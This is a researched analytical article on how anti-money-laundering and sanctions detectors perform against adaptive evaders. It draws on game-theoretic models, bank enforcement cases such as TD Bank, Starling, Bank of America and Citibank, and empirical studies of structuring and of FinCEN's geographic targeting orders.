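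In this game, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier and the other, Contestant, responds to it. Contestant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so it will change a rejected application only if the change costs less than 2. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses a reply. Jury does best by predicting the reply. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 20 more to get a child in. The school can require 120. Families with fewer than 100 books won't buy enough to qualify, but families with just over 100 have to buy books they don't need.

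The equivalent in sanctions screening would be to lower the alert threshold until changing a name enough to avoid an alert was no longer worthwhile for an evader. This would produce many more alerts on innocent people, who would be burdened much as the families are. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for finding a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure, as with the price of books. They also proved that the problem is computationally intractable for general costs, under standard assumptions.

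Unlike Jury, banks do not publish their detectors. Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy and concluded that it "is not a robust solution to the problem", because information can leak and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses the case in which Jury keeps the classifier private and Contestant has to estimate it from other people's results. This is closer to a sanctioned person's position, although sanctions lists are public.

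### When the detector changes the data

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced a more general theory called performative prediction, which covers any model whose use changes the data it later receives. The theory requires only a rule that links each possible model to the data that would result from using it, not a strategic opponent. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, explains that the theory replaces assumptions about people's goals with assumptions that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model.

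*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines the theory's two standards for a good model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it brings about. This corresponds to Jury's position, since the designer anticipates the response. A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower error on the data it brings about, with those data held fixed. A bank with a stable detector would have no reason to change it after retraining on its latest cases.

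A bank that anticipates how evaders will respond can miss far fewer cases than one that keeps reacting to them. Suppose a bank handles two types of case but has enough analysts to review only one type carefully. Careful review misses 10% of cases, and ordinary review misses 50%. If the bank always gives careful review to the type that was common last month, evaders can switch to the other type, and the bank misses 50% of their cases every month. If it instead divides careful review equally between the types, it misses 30% of each, and evaders gain nothing by switching.

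Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining settles on a stable model when a quantity called ρ is below 1. Roughly, ρ is how far the data move for a given change in the model, multiplied by how far the best model moves for a given change in the data. When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding equilibria in general games, which probably no efficient method can do.

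Evasion may often be one of the difficult cases. If all evaders prefer the weakest type, a small change that makes a different type the weakest could make them all switch at once. Records of how real evaders have responded to controls could show how often they behave this way.

### What it costs to move

In the games of Dalvi and Hardt, only the effort or expense of changing the case deters an evader, but real evaders also risk detection. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds this risk by letting the designer check some of the claims people make.

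In their example, a rejected loan applicant could earn a credential honestly, at a cost of 0.6, or fake a report of assets, at a cost of 0.2. Approval is worth 1 and detection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be approved loses 2 if the lender detects the fake. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so faking costs 0.3 in total and the applicant fakes. If the lender detects 40%, faking costs 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

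In general, a person stops faking a particular claim when

probability of detection × loss if detected ≥ what the person gains by faking it.

In this example, faking saves the applicant 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 compared with the honest route, so the lender has to detect at least 20% of fakes to deter faking. A sanctioned person usually has no honest route to an account, so the alternative to faking is giving up, which is worth 0. If the applicant in the example had no honest route either, faking would gain them 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the lender would have to detect at least 40% of fakes. Deterring them would therefore take twice as much detection, or a heavier penalty.

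A high miss rate therefore may not attract evaders. An evader who knows that a type has a 31% miss rate also knows that 69% of attempts in it fail, and may stay away if they would lose enough by being caught. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that when people differ in how much they lose from detection, the best level of checking deters only some of them, because checks cost money. They also assume that people know the probability of detection in advance, which an evader facing a bank is unlikely to know.

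Launderers may learn over time which transactions escape detection. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models launderers who watch which transactions the authorities freeze, then choose their next ones to maximise the expected value laundered minus the probability of detection multiplied by its cost. In the model, a freeze stops some money but also gives launderers information and removes accounts from the network that the banks' detectors learn from. Ni and colleagues assume this behaviour and illustrate their theory with 1.4 million synthetic transactions, so the model cannot show how quickly real launderers learn.

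*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes serious obstacles to this kind of learning for card fraudsters. They need stolen or cloned cards, which cost money, and the bank may block some of them during testing. An approved payment is weak evidence that a method works, because investigators may still block the card afterwards. The detector also uses information the fraudster cannot see, such as the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal, and it treats the same purchase differently depending on the card's history. Banks also keep updating their models, so the fraudster's knowledge goes out of date.

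Most of these obstacles depend on how many cards the fraudster has. A fraudster with unlimited cards could use each one once and learn quickly, but Lunghi and colleagues say that researchers don't know how many cards would make the threat realistic. They warn that underestimating adaptive fraudsters leaves a bank open to them, while overestimating them may lead it to accept a less accurate detector, and so more false alarms or more missed ordinary frauds, for no benefit.

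### Repeated attempts

An evader who fails once may try again with another account, card or bank. If each attempt has a probability p of passing and the attempts are independent, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this to Huyut's average miss rate and to the miss rate for the weakest type.

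| Attempts | p = 6.9% | p = 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 31% |
| 2 | 13% | 52% |
| 5 | 30% | 84% |
| 10 | 51% | 98% |

Even at the average miss rate, an evader with ten independent attempts has about an even chance of getting through. The expected number of attempts needed to succeed is 1/p, where p is the miss rate. Finding the weakest type reduces that number from about 14 at the average miss rate to about 3. If each attempt needs a new set of documents, the difference could decide whether evasion is worthwhile.

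The formula overstates an evader's chance of success when attempts are correlated. Huyut's name search always returns the same result for the same name, so an evader with a fixed spelling has the same 31% chance of getting through after ten attempts as after one. Trying another bank helps little if that bank uses the same matching software, list and threshold. Further attempts help only if the evader changes something the detector responds to.

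It also overstates the danger when one detected attempt ends the evader's chances. If the bank freezes the money and closes the account after the first alert, and the evader has no other identity to use, only the first attempt counts and the probability of success is p. Repetition can also hurt the evader. A launderer who needs to pass ten payments through one account, each with a 90% chance of avoiding detection, has only a 35% chance of getting all ten through (0.9^10 = 0.35).

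Most evaders probably get more than one attempt, but not an unlimited number of fresh ones. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a pass moves a person up a level, a failure moves them down and an uncertain result leaves them where they are. It shows that if the tests become harder in small enough steps, honest effort can leave a person better off than cheating in the long run, even though cheating is easier at every step. Its examples are students and job applicants, who can improve honestly. The part that applies to banks is that an early failure makes later attempts less valuable, which the formula for independent attempts leaves out.

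The formula can also understate the danger because it keeps p constant. An evader who changes one detail after each rejection and watches the result may have a better chance each time. The delays that Lunghi and colleagues describe slow this learning in card fraud, but an evader who gets an immediate and final answer can learn much faster.

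## The view that the detector's accuracy is not the main thing to measure

A third view is that banks and researchers focus too much on accuracy. One argument for this view is that coverage, the share of illicit cases that a detector examines, matters more than how accurately it classifies them. The selection formula assumes that a detector examines every illicit case, but some money passes through accounts that nobody monitors, and some goes to people whose names are missing from the list a bank uses. Another argument is that controls work mainly by making crime costly and risky, so a detector that misses most cases can still succeed.

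### Money that no detector examines

Suppose a detector examines a share c of a bank's illicit payments and has a recall of r on those it examines. The bank as a whole then catches

overall recall = c × r.

Tests of detectors measure r. The case against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, suggests that c can be very small. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaching the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. It agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to resolve the Justice Department's case, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

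Prosecutors said TD had failed for more than a decade to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions, according to the ABA Journal's *DOJ announces $3B in fines for landmark money-laundering case*. They said about 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. TD had chosen to leave most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers between banks out of its automated monitoring.

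If illicit payments were distributed like the rest, c was about 0.08. A detector with a recall of 50% would then have caught 4% of the bank's illicit payments, and a perfect one 8%. If the bank had applied the 50% detector to every payment, it would have caught half of the illicit ones. c may have been higher, because the 92% includes many wage and bill payments, which launderers may use less than cash.

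Launderers knew that TD Bank was lax. The Justice Department quotes the Attorney General as saying, "By making its services convenient for criminals, TD Bank became one." Prosecutors described three networks that moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest moved over $470 million, and the man who ran it chose TD because its policies were the most permissive. His group bribed employees with gift cards worth more than $57,000, according to Courthouse News. Banks must report cash deposits over $10,000, but when the group deposited far more than that at a time, clerks left the depositors' names out of the reports. In another of the schemes, five employees helped supply bank cards that launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia.

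The largest network thus relied on the staff at least as much as on the unmonitored payment types. The clerks could see the cash on the counter, and a more accurate detector would not have changed how they handled it.

The FCA (2024), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, found that the software of Starling, a British online bank, had screened customers against only a fraction of the names on the official British sanctions list since 2017, and fined the bank £29 million. According to the FCA, Starling discovered the gap in January 2023, by which time the bank had grown from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. The law firm Stephenson Harwood quotes an internal review that found a "capability gap" among the bank's leaders in understanding sanctions rules. Starling later reported several potential sanctions breaches to the authorities, according to City AM's *Starling Bank fined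 £29m for ‘shockingly lax’ financial crime controls*.

Starling's software held only part of the sanctions list. It could have scored perfectly on a test using misspelled versions of the names it held, yet anyone on the missing part of the list could have opened an account under their own name. The FCA reported no evidence that anybody knew this. Starling also opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing to stop, a failure that occurs before any detector examines a payment.

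Hidden ownership causes a similar problem, because British sanctions, like American ones, cover unlisted companies that belong to a sanctioned person. In May 2026, OFSI penalised Deutsche Bank for two payments involving a company that a sanctioned person had recently acquired. The bank had screened the company, but the software raised no alert because the vendor's data did not include the owner, as WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) explains. OFSI acted partly because the second payment came a month after the first, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *UK sanctions watchdog fines Deutsche Bank after Russia-linked payments slip through screening* (2026). No method of comparing names could have caught either payment, because the sanctioned name was not in the data.

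### Bank of America

The largest penalties of 2026 followed a mixture of failures. In October, the Treasury Department's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America* put the total at more than $1.21 billion. Most of it concerned money laundering between 2018 and 2025. In the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, the bank admitted that it broke the law wilfully. In this type of case, "wilfully" covers reckless disregard and wilful blindness, so the admission does not mean that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

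Bank of America failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions and was late in reporting more than $5 billion of suspicious ones, over $1 billion of which involved Chinese money-laundering networks or other official priorities, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, had already criticised the thresholds in the bank's monitoring in its *Consent Order* (2024), so the settings were at fault as well as the coverage. Investigators also found that the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to identify suspicious activity, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. Launderers evidently used Bank of America, but the Treasury did not say that they had chosen it because of these weaknesses.

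Bank of America also paid OFAC $11.7 million to settle 475 apparent sanctions violations worth $14.8 million. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), from a specialist website, reports that about 97% of the value went through 35 blocked banks because the bank's payment software chose intermediary banks from a vendor's directory that still listed them.

The sanctions software did screen these payments. Some passed because the bank had not yet updated its filter, and others because analysts wrongly dismissed the alerts. A suppression rule then automatically released any alert identical to one that an analyst had already cleared, so one wrong decision could let through a series of payments.

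In another part of the case, the software matched customers correctly, but the bank was slow to act. A design flaw gave low or medium priority to alerts with exact matches on both name and date of birth. Three sanctioned people made 31 transactions before the bank corrected the flaw. In 2023, a vendor's mistake left the watchlist out of date for five weeks. A test of name matching would not have detected either problem.

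### Citibank

OFSI fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million in August 2026 for 970 payments worth £19.7 million, most of them made in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The penalty notice gives enough detail to group the payments by cause, though the figures for the groups add up to slightly more than OFSI's totals.

| Main cause | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching did not allow for a Russian company prefix | 328 | £5.4m |
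| Alerts waited in a queue, or staff misjudged who owned a company | 244 | £6.5m |
| The software screened a payment before the chain of banks was complete, or the message omitted the final bank | 39 | £5.2m |
| Internal lists lacked the codes that identify banks in payment messages | 165 | £0.7m |
| The bank took its own charges from frozen accounts or corrected errors on them | 177 | £0.1m |
| Other staff errors | 20 | £2.3m |

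The top row is the only one in which the software checked a sanctioned name and failed to recognise it. OFSI's list had "Sovcomflot", a Russian shipping company, and Citibank's records had "PAO Sovcomflot" (PAO indicates a public company). Slow manual work to restrict the accounts also contributed to those breaches. Better name matching would have addressed about a quarter of the money.

OFSI found that Citibank did not try to evade the sanctions, and it described no customer who deliberately exploited the faults. But £4.3 million went through the accounts of one Russian's companies within 24 hours of his designation. OFSI did not discuss whether this was ordinary business or an attempt to move money before the bank acted.

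### Spelling variants at Apple and Amazon

In an older American case, sanctions screening probably failed without anyone trying to evade it. Apple paid OFAC $466,912 in 2019 over 47 payments connected with a sanctioned Slovenian software company. OFAC's list had "SIS d.o.o.", Apple's records had "SIS DOO", and Apple's screening tool did not match the two versions of the abbreviation for a limited company. SIS already had its developer account when OFAC listed it in 2015, so it could not have chosen the spelling to get past the new listing. Apple also missed a sanctioned individual recorded as the account's administrator, because its screening did not cover administrators.

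Amazon paid $134,523 in 2020, partly because its software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", although American sanctions covered Crimea. The customer may have used that spelling out of habit or to avoid a check. In several hundred other cases, the software failed to flag names and addresses that exactly matched the sanctions list.

These cases, along with Sovcomflot, support the view that better matching would prevent many ordinary misses. A language model of the kind Allen and Hatfield tested might well have recognised the company abbreviations. Simple clean-up rules would have worked only if someone had included the Slovenian and Russian forms.

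### Model, settings or coverage

The table sorts the cases by where the failure lay and whether there is evidence that an evader exploited it on purpose.

| Case | Where the failure lay | Deliberate exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | Coverage, by the bank's choice; complicit staff | Yes, according to prosecutors |
| Starling | Coverage: part of the list missing | None reported |
| Deutsche Bank | Coverage: owner missing from the data | None reported |
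| Bank of America, money laundering | Settings and coverage | Laundering networks used the bank, but no evidence that they knew its gaps |
| Bank of America, sanctions | Settings, outdated lists and staff errors | One possible attempt, described below |
| Citibank | Settings, missing data, alert backlog and staff errors | None reported |
| Apple | Name matching; coverage of administrators | Not in the original miss |
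| Amazon | Name and address matching | Unknown |

Misclassification by a trained model was not the main cause of any of these failures. This favours the coverage argument, but enforcement cases are a skewed sample. Regulators can find a missing sanctions list or a neglected alert queue in a bank's own records. A launderer who gets past a well-run detector leaves much less for them to find, and the bank may have broken no rule. The cases show that coverage failures are large and common enough to matter, but not that they account for most of the illicit money that gets through.

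### Evaders can choose a gap in coverage

Supporters of the selection argument can reply that a gap in coverage is just a case type with a miss rate of 100%. Suppose a bank monitors 95% of its payments with a recall of 90%. If illicit payments are spread like the others, it catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and misses 14.5%. If half of its evaders find the gap and move all their payments there, it misses

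0.5 × 14.5% + 0.5 × 100% = 57%.

A bank that leaves 5% of its payments unchecked can therefore miss far more than 5% of the illicit ones. The TD case shows that evaders do sometimes choose banks in this way, and that they can learn which to choose by depositing a bag of cash and seeing whether the clerk asks questions. Starling's gap was much harder to notice from outside, because an accepted customer could not tell whether the software had compared their name with a complete list.

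Gaps often last long enough for evaders to find them. In 2014, OFAC criticised Bank of America for failing to adequately fix a known fault in a screening tool for more than two years. In June 2026, the bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, paid a fine after leaving a known flaw in its monitoring software uncorrected for years, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026).

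UBS Financial Services is a similar case. It agreed in 2018 to correct its monitoring, and in August 2026 it paid $125 million, largely for failing to do so (Miller & Chevalier, *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*, 2026). Meanwhile, more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion went unmonitored, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

Accuracy also affects how much of its volume a bank can monitor. If TD had extended its monitoring from 8% of its volume to all of it, at the same false alarm rate, its analysts would have faced about 12 times as many false alarms. Citibank's alerts waited for weeks because there were too many to check by hand. Rescreening customers in 2023 produced more alerts than Bank of America could handle, and a sanctioned man's business kept its account until 14 months after his designation. A more precise detector would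 have shortened these queues, so a bank that wants to close gaps in its monitoring has a reason to care about false alarms.

### Deterrence with a high miss rate

The deterrence argument accepts that many illicit cases will pass, and counts a control as a success if fewer people try. It relies on the condition from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's loan example, with the cost of evasion written as a separate term, k, which covers such things as false documents or other people's accounts. If G is what an evader gains when an attempt passes, q the probability of losing the money and P the size of the loss compared with passing, the attempt is not worthwhile when

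G ≤ q × P + k.

Suppose that a professional launderer takes $100,000 from a client and promises to return $85,000 of clean money. If the attempt passes, the launderer gains $15,000. If the bank freezes the money, the launderer still owes $85,000, which is $100,000 worse than passing. The accounts and documents cost $5,000. The attempt stops being profitable when

q = (15,000 − 5,000) / 100,000 = 10%.

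A control that misses nearly 90% of such attempts could still put this launderer out of business. On this argument, low estimates of how much laundered money the authorities seize do not prove that the controls fail. A bank might also do more good by making evasion more expensive than by raising its recall from 80% to 90%.

But the condition depends on people losing money, and a flag on a payment does not by itself cause a loss. In transaction monitoring, the money has usually moved already, and the bank may only send a report. If only one flagged case in five leads to a loss, the detector needs a recall of 50% for q to equal 10%. Bank of America reported $5 billion of suspicious transactions late, and those late reports probably cost launderers less than prompt ones would have.

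The miss rate an evader faces also depends on the route they choose, and it may be very different from the average. The table applies the example to a bank where q is 20% on average but lower on two of the available routes.

| Route | q | Launderer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the bank | 20% | −$10,000 |
| A weakly monitored account type | 5% | $5,000 |
| An unmonitored payment type | 0% | $10,000 |

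The average is twice the level needed to deter the launderer, but either weak route is still profitable. Evasion may also cost a large operation little. TD's largest network spent about 12 cents on gift cards for every $1,000 it moved ($57,000 out of $470 million), although it surely had other expenses. With evasion costs close to zero, the launderer in the example would give up only if q reached 15%.

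For some sanctioned people, P is close to zero because their money is already frozen. In April 2025, Bank of America restricted two business accounts after OFAC designated a person authorized to sign for them. A week later, the owner, that person's adult child, asked to close the accounts and move the money to an unrestricted one. Staff mistakenly approved the request and transferred $189,869, which the bank blocked again before the owner could use it, according to Mr. Sanctions. The owner's motive is unclear, and they may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, the request took almost no effort and the owner was no worse off when it failed, so the risk of detection could hardly have discouraged it.

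Deterrence can work without high recall on every route, because the condition applies to each route separately. On the weakly monitored account type, q × P is only $5,000, so the bank needs evasion to cost at least $10,000 instead of $5,000. Requiring an extra document that is expensive to fake could raise the cost that much, even if the detector caught no more cases. On the unmonitored route, evasion would have to cost the same launderer $15,000, but an existing customer with a suitable account may face almost no costs. Deterred launderers may also move to another bank, so deterrence at one bank does not necessarily reduce the total amount laundered.

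## How money launderers and fraudsters have responded to new controls

When a bank or government tightens a control, illicit activity can stop, move elsewhere, or stay and change form. A launderer who pays cash into one bank may give up, go to another bank, or keep the account and split the deposits. In all three cases, the first bank sees fewer deposits of the original kind.

Suppose a bank finds 1,000 suspicious cash deposits in a year, tightens its rule and finds 600 the next year. Of the missing 400, 250 went to a rival bank, 100 became card payments that the rule doesn't cover, and 50 stopped. The bank sees a 40% fall, but laundering fell by only 5%. To measure the real effect, a researcher needs records from the places evaders might have gone, and a comparison with places or amounts that the control didn't apply to.

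The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that criminals look for weak points in banks' compliance, as the launderers who chose TD Bank did. Researchers have tried to measure how common this is, with very uneven results.

### Splitting cash

The oldest known response is structuring, which means splitting a large sum into transactions small enough to avoid being reported. A 1970 law requires American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Criminals were structuring by the mid-1980s, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986, as Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer recount in *Searching for Smurfs* (2023).

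FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* defines the offence by its purpose, which must be to evade the reporting rules. A shopkeeper who banks $8,000 every Friday because that is the week's takings has done nothing wrong, so amounts alone cannot show who is structuring. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. These reports don't help much either, because they record people who went over the limit, and successful structurers stay under it.

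Suspicious activity reports catch some structuring. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper, examines ten years of these reports and finds a statistically significant rise in reported structuring when many cash-heavy businesses closed in spring 2020. It attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing their cash with these businesses' takings and, after the closures, had to make more suspicious-looking deposits.

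If so, the laundering changed form within weeks and became easier to see. But the pandemic also changed how honest people handled cash and what bank staff noticed, and a count of reports can't separate these effects. The closures also removed a laundering route without being a control aimed at launderers.

### Public and secret thresholds

A more direct test is to examine transaction amounts. If people avoid a threshold, there will be unusually many transactions just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of transactions at amounts further from the threshold, use the curve to predict how many should lie near the threshold, and compare the prediction with the actual number.

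*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) applied this test to cryptocurrency. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, recommended that exchanges check the identity of customers who trade at least $1,000 or €1,000. Some countries adopted the threshold, some told exchanges to check everyone, and others had not yet acted. Nershi collected data on 150 million trades from 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months in 2020.

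Trades bunched below the threshold in countries that used one, but not where exchanges had to check everyone or in member countries that had not yet brought in the rules. Nershi also compared exchanges in the British Virgin Islands, before and after the territory introduced a threshold, with unregulated exchanges. The share of trades $50 and $10 below the threshold rose in the British Virgin Islands and did not change on the unregulated exchanges. It did not rise below other round amounts.

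This is good evidence that customers respond to a public threshold within about a year. The activity stayed on the same exchanges in a slightly different form. The evidence about launderers is weaker, because the trades don't show who made them. The check was free and customers had to pass it only once, so avoiding it suggests a strong wish for privacy, which many honest cryptocurrency users have.

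Banks also set thresholds of their own, which they keep secret. Jensen and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Danish bank Spar Nord, tested whether launderers had learned that bank's thresholds. They examined about 50,000 transactions of one kind (type A) and 250,000 of another (type B), nearly all from 2019. Their measure adds the surplus below the threshold to the shortage above it:

bunching = (observed − expected, below) + (expected − observed, above),

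as a percentage of all transactions. They first tried the method on simulated data, with and without people splitting transactions. The range in the table is how far above the threshold they looked for missing transactions.

| Type and range | Simulation, nobody splitting | Simulation, 0.5% of transactions split | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, narrow | −0.06 | 1.20 | −0.97 |
| A, wide | −0.46 | 1.05 | −3.22 |
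| B, narrow | −0.02 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| B, middle | −0.02 | 1.50 | −0.27 |
| B, wide | −0.05 | 1.88 | −0.46 |

Jensen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of transaction splitting, and therefore no evidence that the thresholds had leaked. The type B figures support this conclusion. In the simulations, splitting 0.5% of transactions adds 1.3 to 1.9 points, while the real figures are near zero. But splitting 0.1% would add only about 0.3 points and could have gone unnoticed.

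The type A result is much less convincing. The real data depart from the smooth curve by up to 3 points in the wrong direction, which is more than the effect of splitting 0.5% of transactions, so some launderers could have split type A transactions without pushing the figure above zero.

Together, the two studies suggest that evaders' transactions cluster at a threshold when the evaders know where it is. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy could protect a detector for long, but it may have done so at this bank for at least a year. Alternatively, few launderers may have used the bank, or those who did may have kept their transactions far below any plausible threshold, where a bunching test would not detect them.

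In *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025) consider rules easy to evade once people know how they work. Their detector ignores amounts and looks for the pattern of a split payment, in which money leaves one account, passes through several others and comes together again. They tested it on simulated and public data sets, so they could not observe how launderers would respond.

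### The border orders of 2025 and 2026

The US Treasury has recently changed the cash-reporting threshold for money services businesses (firms outside banking that cash cheques, change currency or send money) near the Mexican border. It did so through a series of geographic targeting orders, which let FinCEN impose extra reporting in a named area for a limited time.

| Period | Area | Cash transactions to report |
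|---|---|---|
| March to September 2025 | 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas | Above $200 |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | The same areas | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| March to September 2026 | Parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| September 2026 to March 2027 | Parts of five Texas and three New Mexico counties | $1,000 to $10,000 |

A federal judge temporarily blocked FinCEN's first southwest border geographic targeting order after a court challenge, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) describes. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) covers the later expansion to a wider area, and Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) covers the current terms.

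These changes could make a good natural experiment. If customers were avoiding reports, transactions should have bunched just below $200 in March 2025, stopped bunching there, and then bunched just below $1,000 in September, only in the covered ZIP codes. No estimate of the response seems to have been published yet. Producing one would require the businesses' full records, because they don't have to report transactions just below the threshold to FinCEN.

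FinCEN encouraged businesses to report customers who seemed to be evading the $200 threshold, but those reports include only the attempts that staff noticed. Customers could also have made transactions of the same size at businesses the orders didn't cover. One later order, which had a $1,000 threshold, exempted businesses protected by a court injunction, and the covered areas stop at ZIP code boundaries.

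### Anonymous purchases of houses

FinCEN applied the same kind of order to housing. Two groups of researchers studied the response using the same data, and one found a very large drop in the targeted purchases while the other found almost no change.

For years, a company could hide its owner when it bought an American house without a mortgage, because no bank had to ask who the owner was. In January 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers, which insure buyers against defects in ownership, to identify the people behind such companies. The first order took effect in March and covered purchases above $1 million in Miami-Dade and $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN added twelve more counties that summer. By the end of 2018 the programme covered 22 counties, with a single threshold of $300,000.

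Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, used records from the property company Zillow to compare purchases just before and after the first order took effect. In a summary for ProMarket (2018), a University of Chicago blog, they estimated that the weekly dollar volume of companies' all-cash purchases fell by 66%. That is equivalent to $45 billion a year, about 7% of the value of all house purchases in their sample of 17 states and Washington, DC.

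The fall was just as large in counties that the orders did not cover. Hundtofte and Rantala suspected that buyers everywhere feared further regulation. They found no clear sign that buyers had switched to trusts, cheaper houses, neighbouring counties or purchases without title insurance. Cash purchases by individuals did rise, perhaps because the same people were buying in another way. If Hundtofte and Rantala were right, most of the activity stopped within weeks.

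Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, traced the fall to missing data. Hundtofte and Rantala had identified companies by a two-letter code in the Zillow records and dropped every purchase with a blank buyer code. From 2015 to 2019, the code was blank for 46% of company buyers but fewer than 1% of individuals. Blanks became much more common in 2016, just as the orders began.

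Companies made about 13% of the purchases in the full records and trusts about 3%. From mid-2016 the code was blank for roughly 12% of buyers, nearly all of them companies or trusts. Roughly three-quarters of company and trust buyers (12 / 16) could therefore have dropped out of the count while buying as many houses as before. The share is probably a little lower for all-cash company purchases, because their codes were blank somewhat less often than those of companies with mortgages.

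The gap also explains why the fall was nationwide. Collin and colleagues rejected the idea that buyers had left the code blank to avoid the orders, because Zillow or its suppliers seem to have assigned the codes and the buyers' names still contained words such as "LLC". Codes were also disappearing even faster for sellers, who had no reason to avoid the orders.

Collin and colleagues then identified companies from the words in their names. They compared 18 counties under the orders with similar counties not yet covered, before and after each announcement. The estimated average effect was a fall of about 4% in the number of all-cash purchases by companies, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%. Purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders should not have affected, fell by about 6%. Only four of 144 versions of the analysis gave a statistically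 significant result.

They also looked for changes of form:

- Prices did not bunch below any of the five reporting thresholds. In the same data, New York prices do bunch below $1 million, where a 1% tax on house sales begins.
- All-cash purchases by trusts did not rise, and neither did the number of company purchases with mortgages from foreign banks or from banks that regulators had penalised.
- In the six counties with usable data, buyers continued to use title companies as often as before.

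The comparison with the tax shows that the method can detect bunching. But every buyer wants to avoid a tax, while only buyers with a reason to hide would lower a price to avoid naming the owner. If there were few such buyers, there would be little bunching even if all of them did this.

The same reasoning limits the main result. If 10% of the companies' all-cash purchases were illicit and the orders stopped every one, the estimate would be about −0.1, well within the confidence interval. The study rules out a fall of 66%, but not the possibility that the orders deterred many launderers.

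Collin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because 37% of the reports under the orders named someone who had also appeared in a suspicious activity report. They blame weak enforcement instead. By August 2019 title companies had filed 23,659 reports, at most about 89% of those due. FinCEN had checked the compliance of one title company out of 29, and as of 2020 officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of a report. The earliest orders also did not cover wire transfers, so some buyers may not have needed to change anything.

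Purchases by newly formed companies in Miami-Dade and Manhattan fell by about 30% after FinCEN's first geographic targeting order. A general slowdown in those two markets is a more likely cause than a response to the order, because total sales and purchases with mortgages fell similarly. By October 2025, FinCEN had postponed a permanent rule until March 2026 and was still renewing the orders, according to American Legal Blogger's *FinCEN Renews Geographic Targeting Order* (2025).

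### Drug money in Colombian banks

Enforcement also seems to have had an effect in Colombia. In July 2008 the country's financial regulator told banks to build systems to detect and manage laundering risk. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026), in *Drug money and bank lending*, found that deposits then fell in the municipalities with the most drug trafficking, relative to deposits elsewhere.

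An earlier draft by Slutzky and colleagues used quarterly deposits for each bank in each municipality from 2006 to 2014, and measured exposure to the drug trade by the cocaine that the authorities had seized there before the rule. After enforcement tightened, annual deposit growth fell by 1.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, compared with a usual growth rate of 9.5%. Randomly reassigning exposure among municipalities a thousand times did not produce a similar result.

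Launderers' response to the rule appeared after about 18 months, in early 2010, when banks had their systems running and the number of laundering cases reaching prosecutors more than doubled in one quarter. Launderers apparently ignored the rule until banks and prosecutors acted on it. This fits the deterrence condition, that a control works only if evaders expect to lose something. The American housing orders led to no known seizures, so they would have given evaders little to fear.

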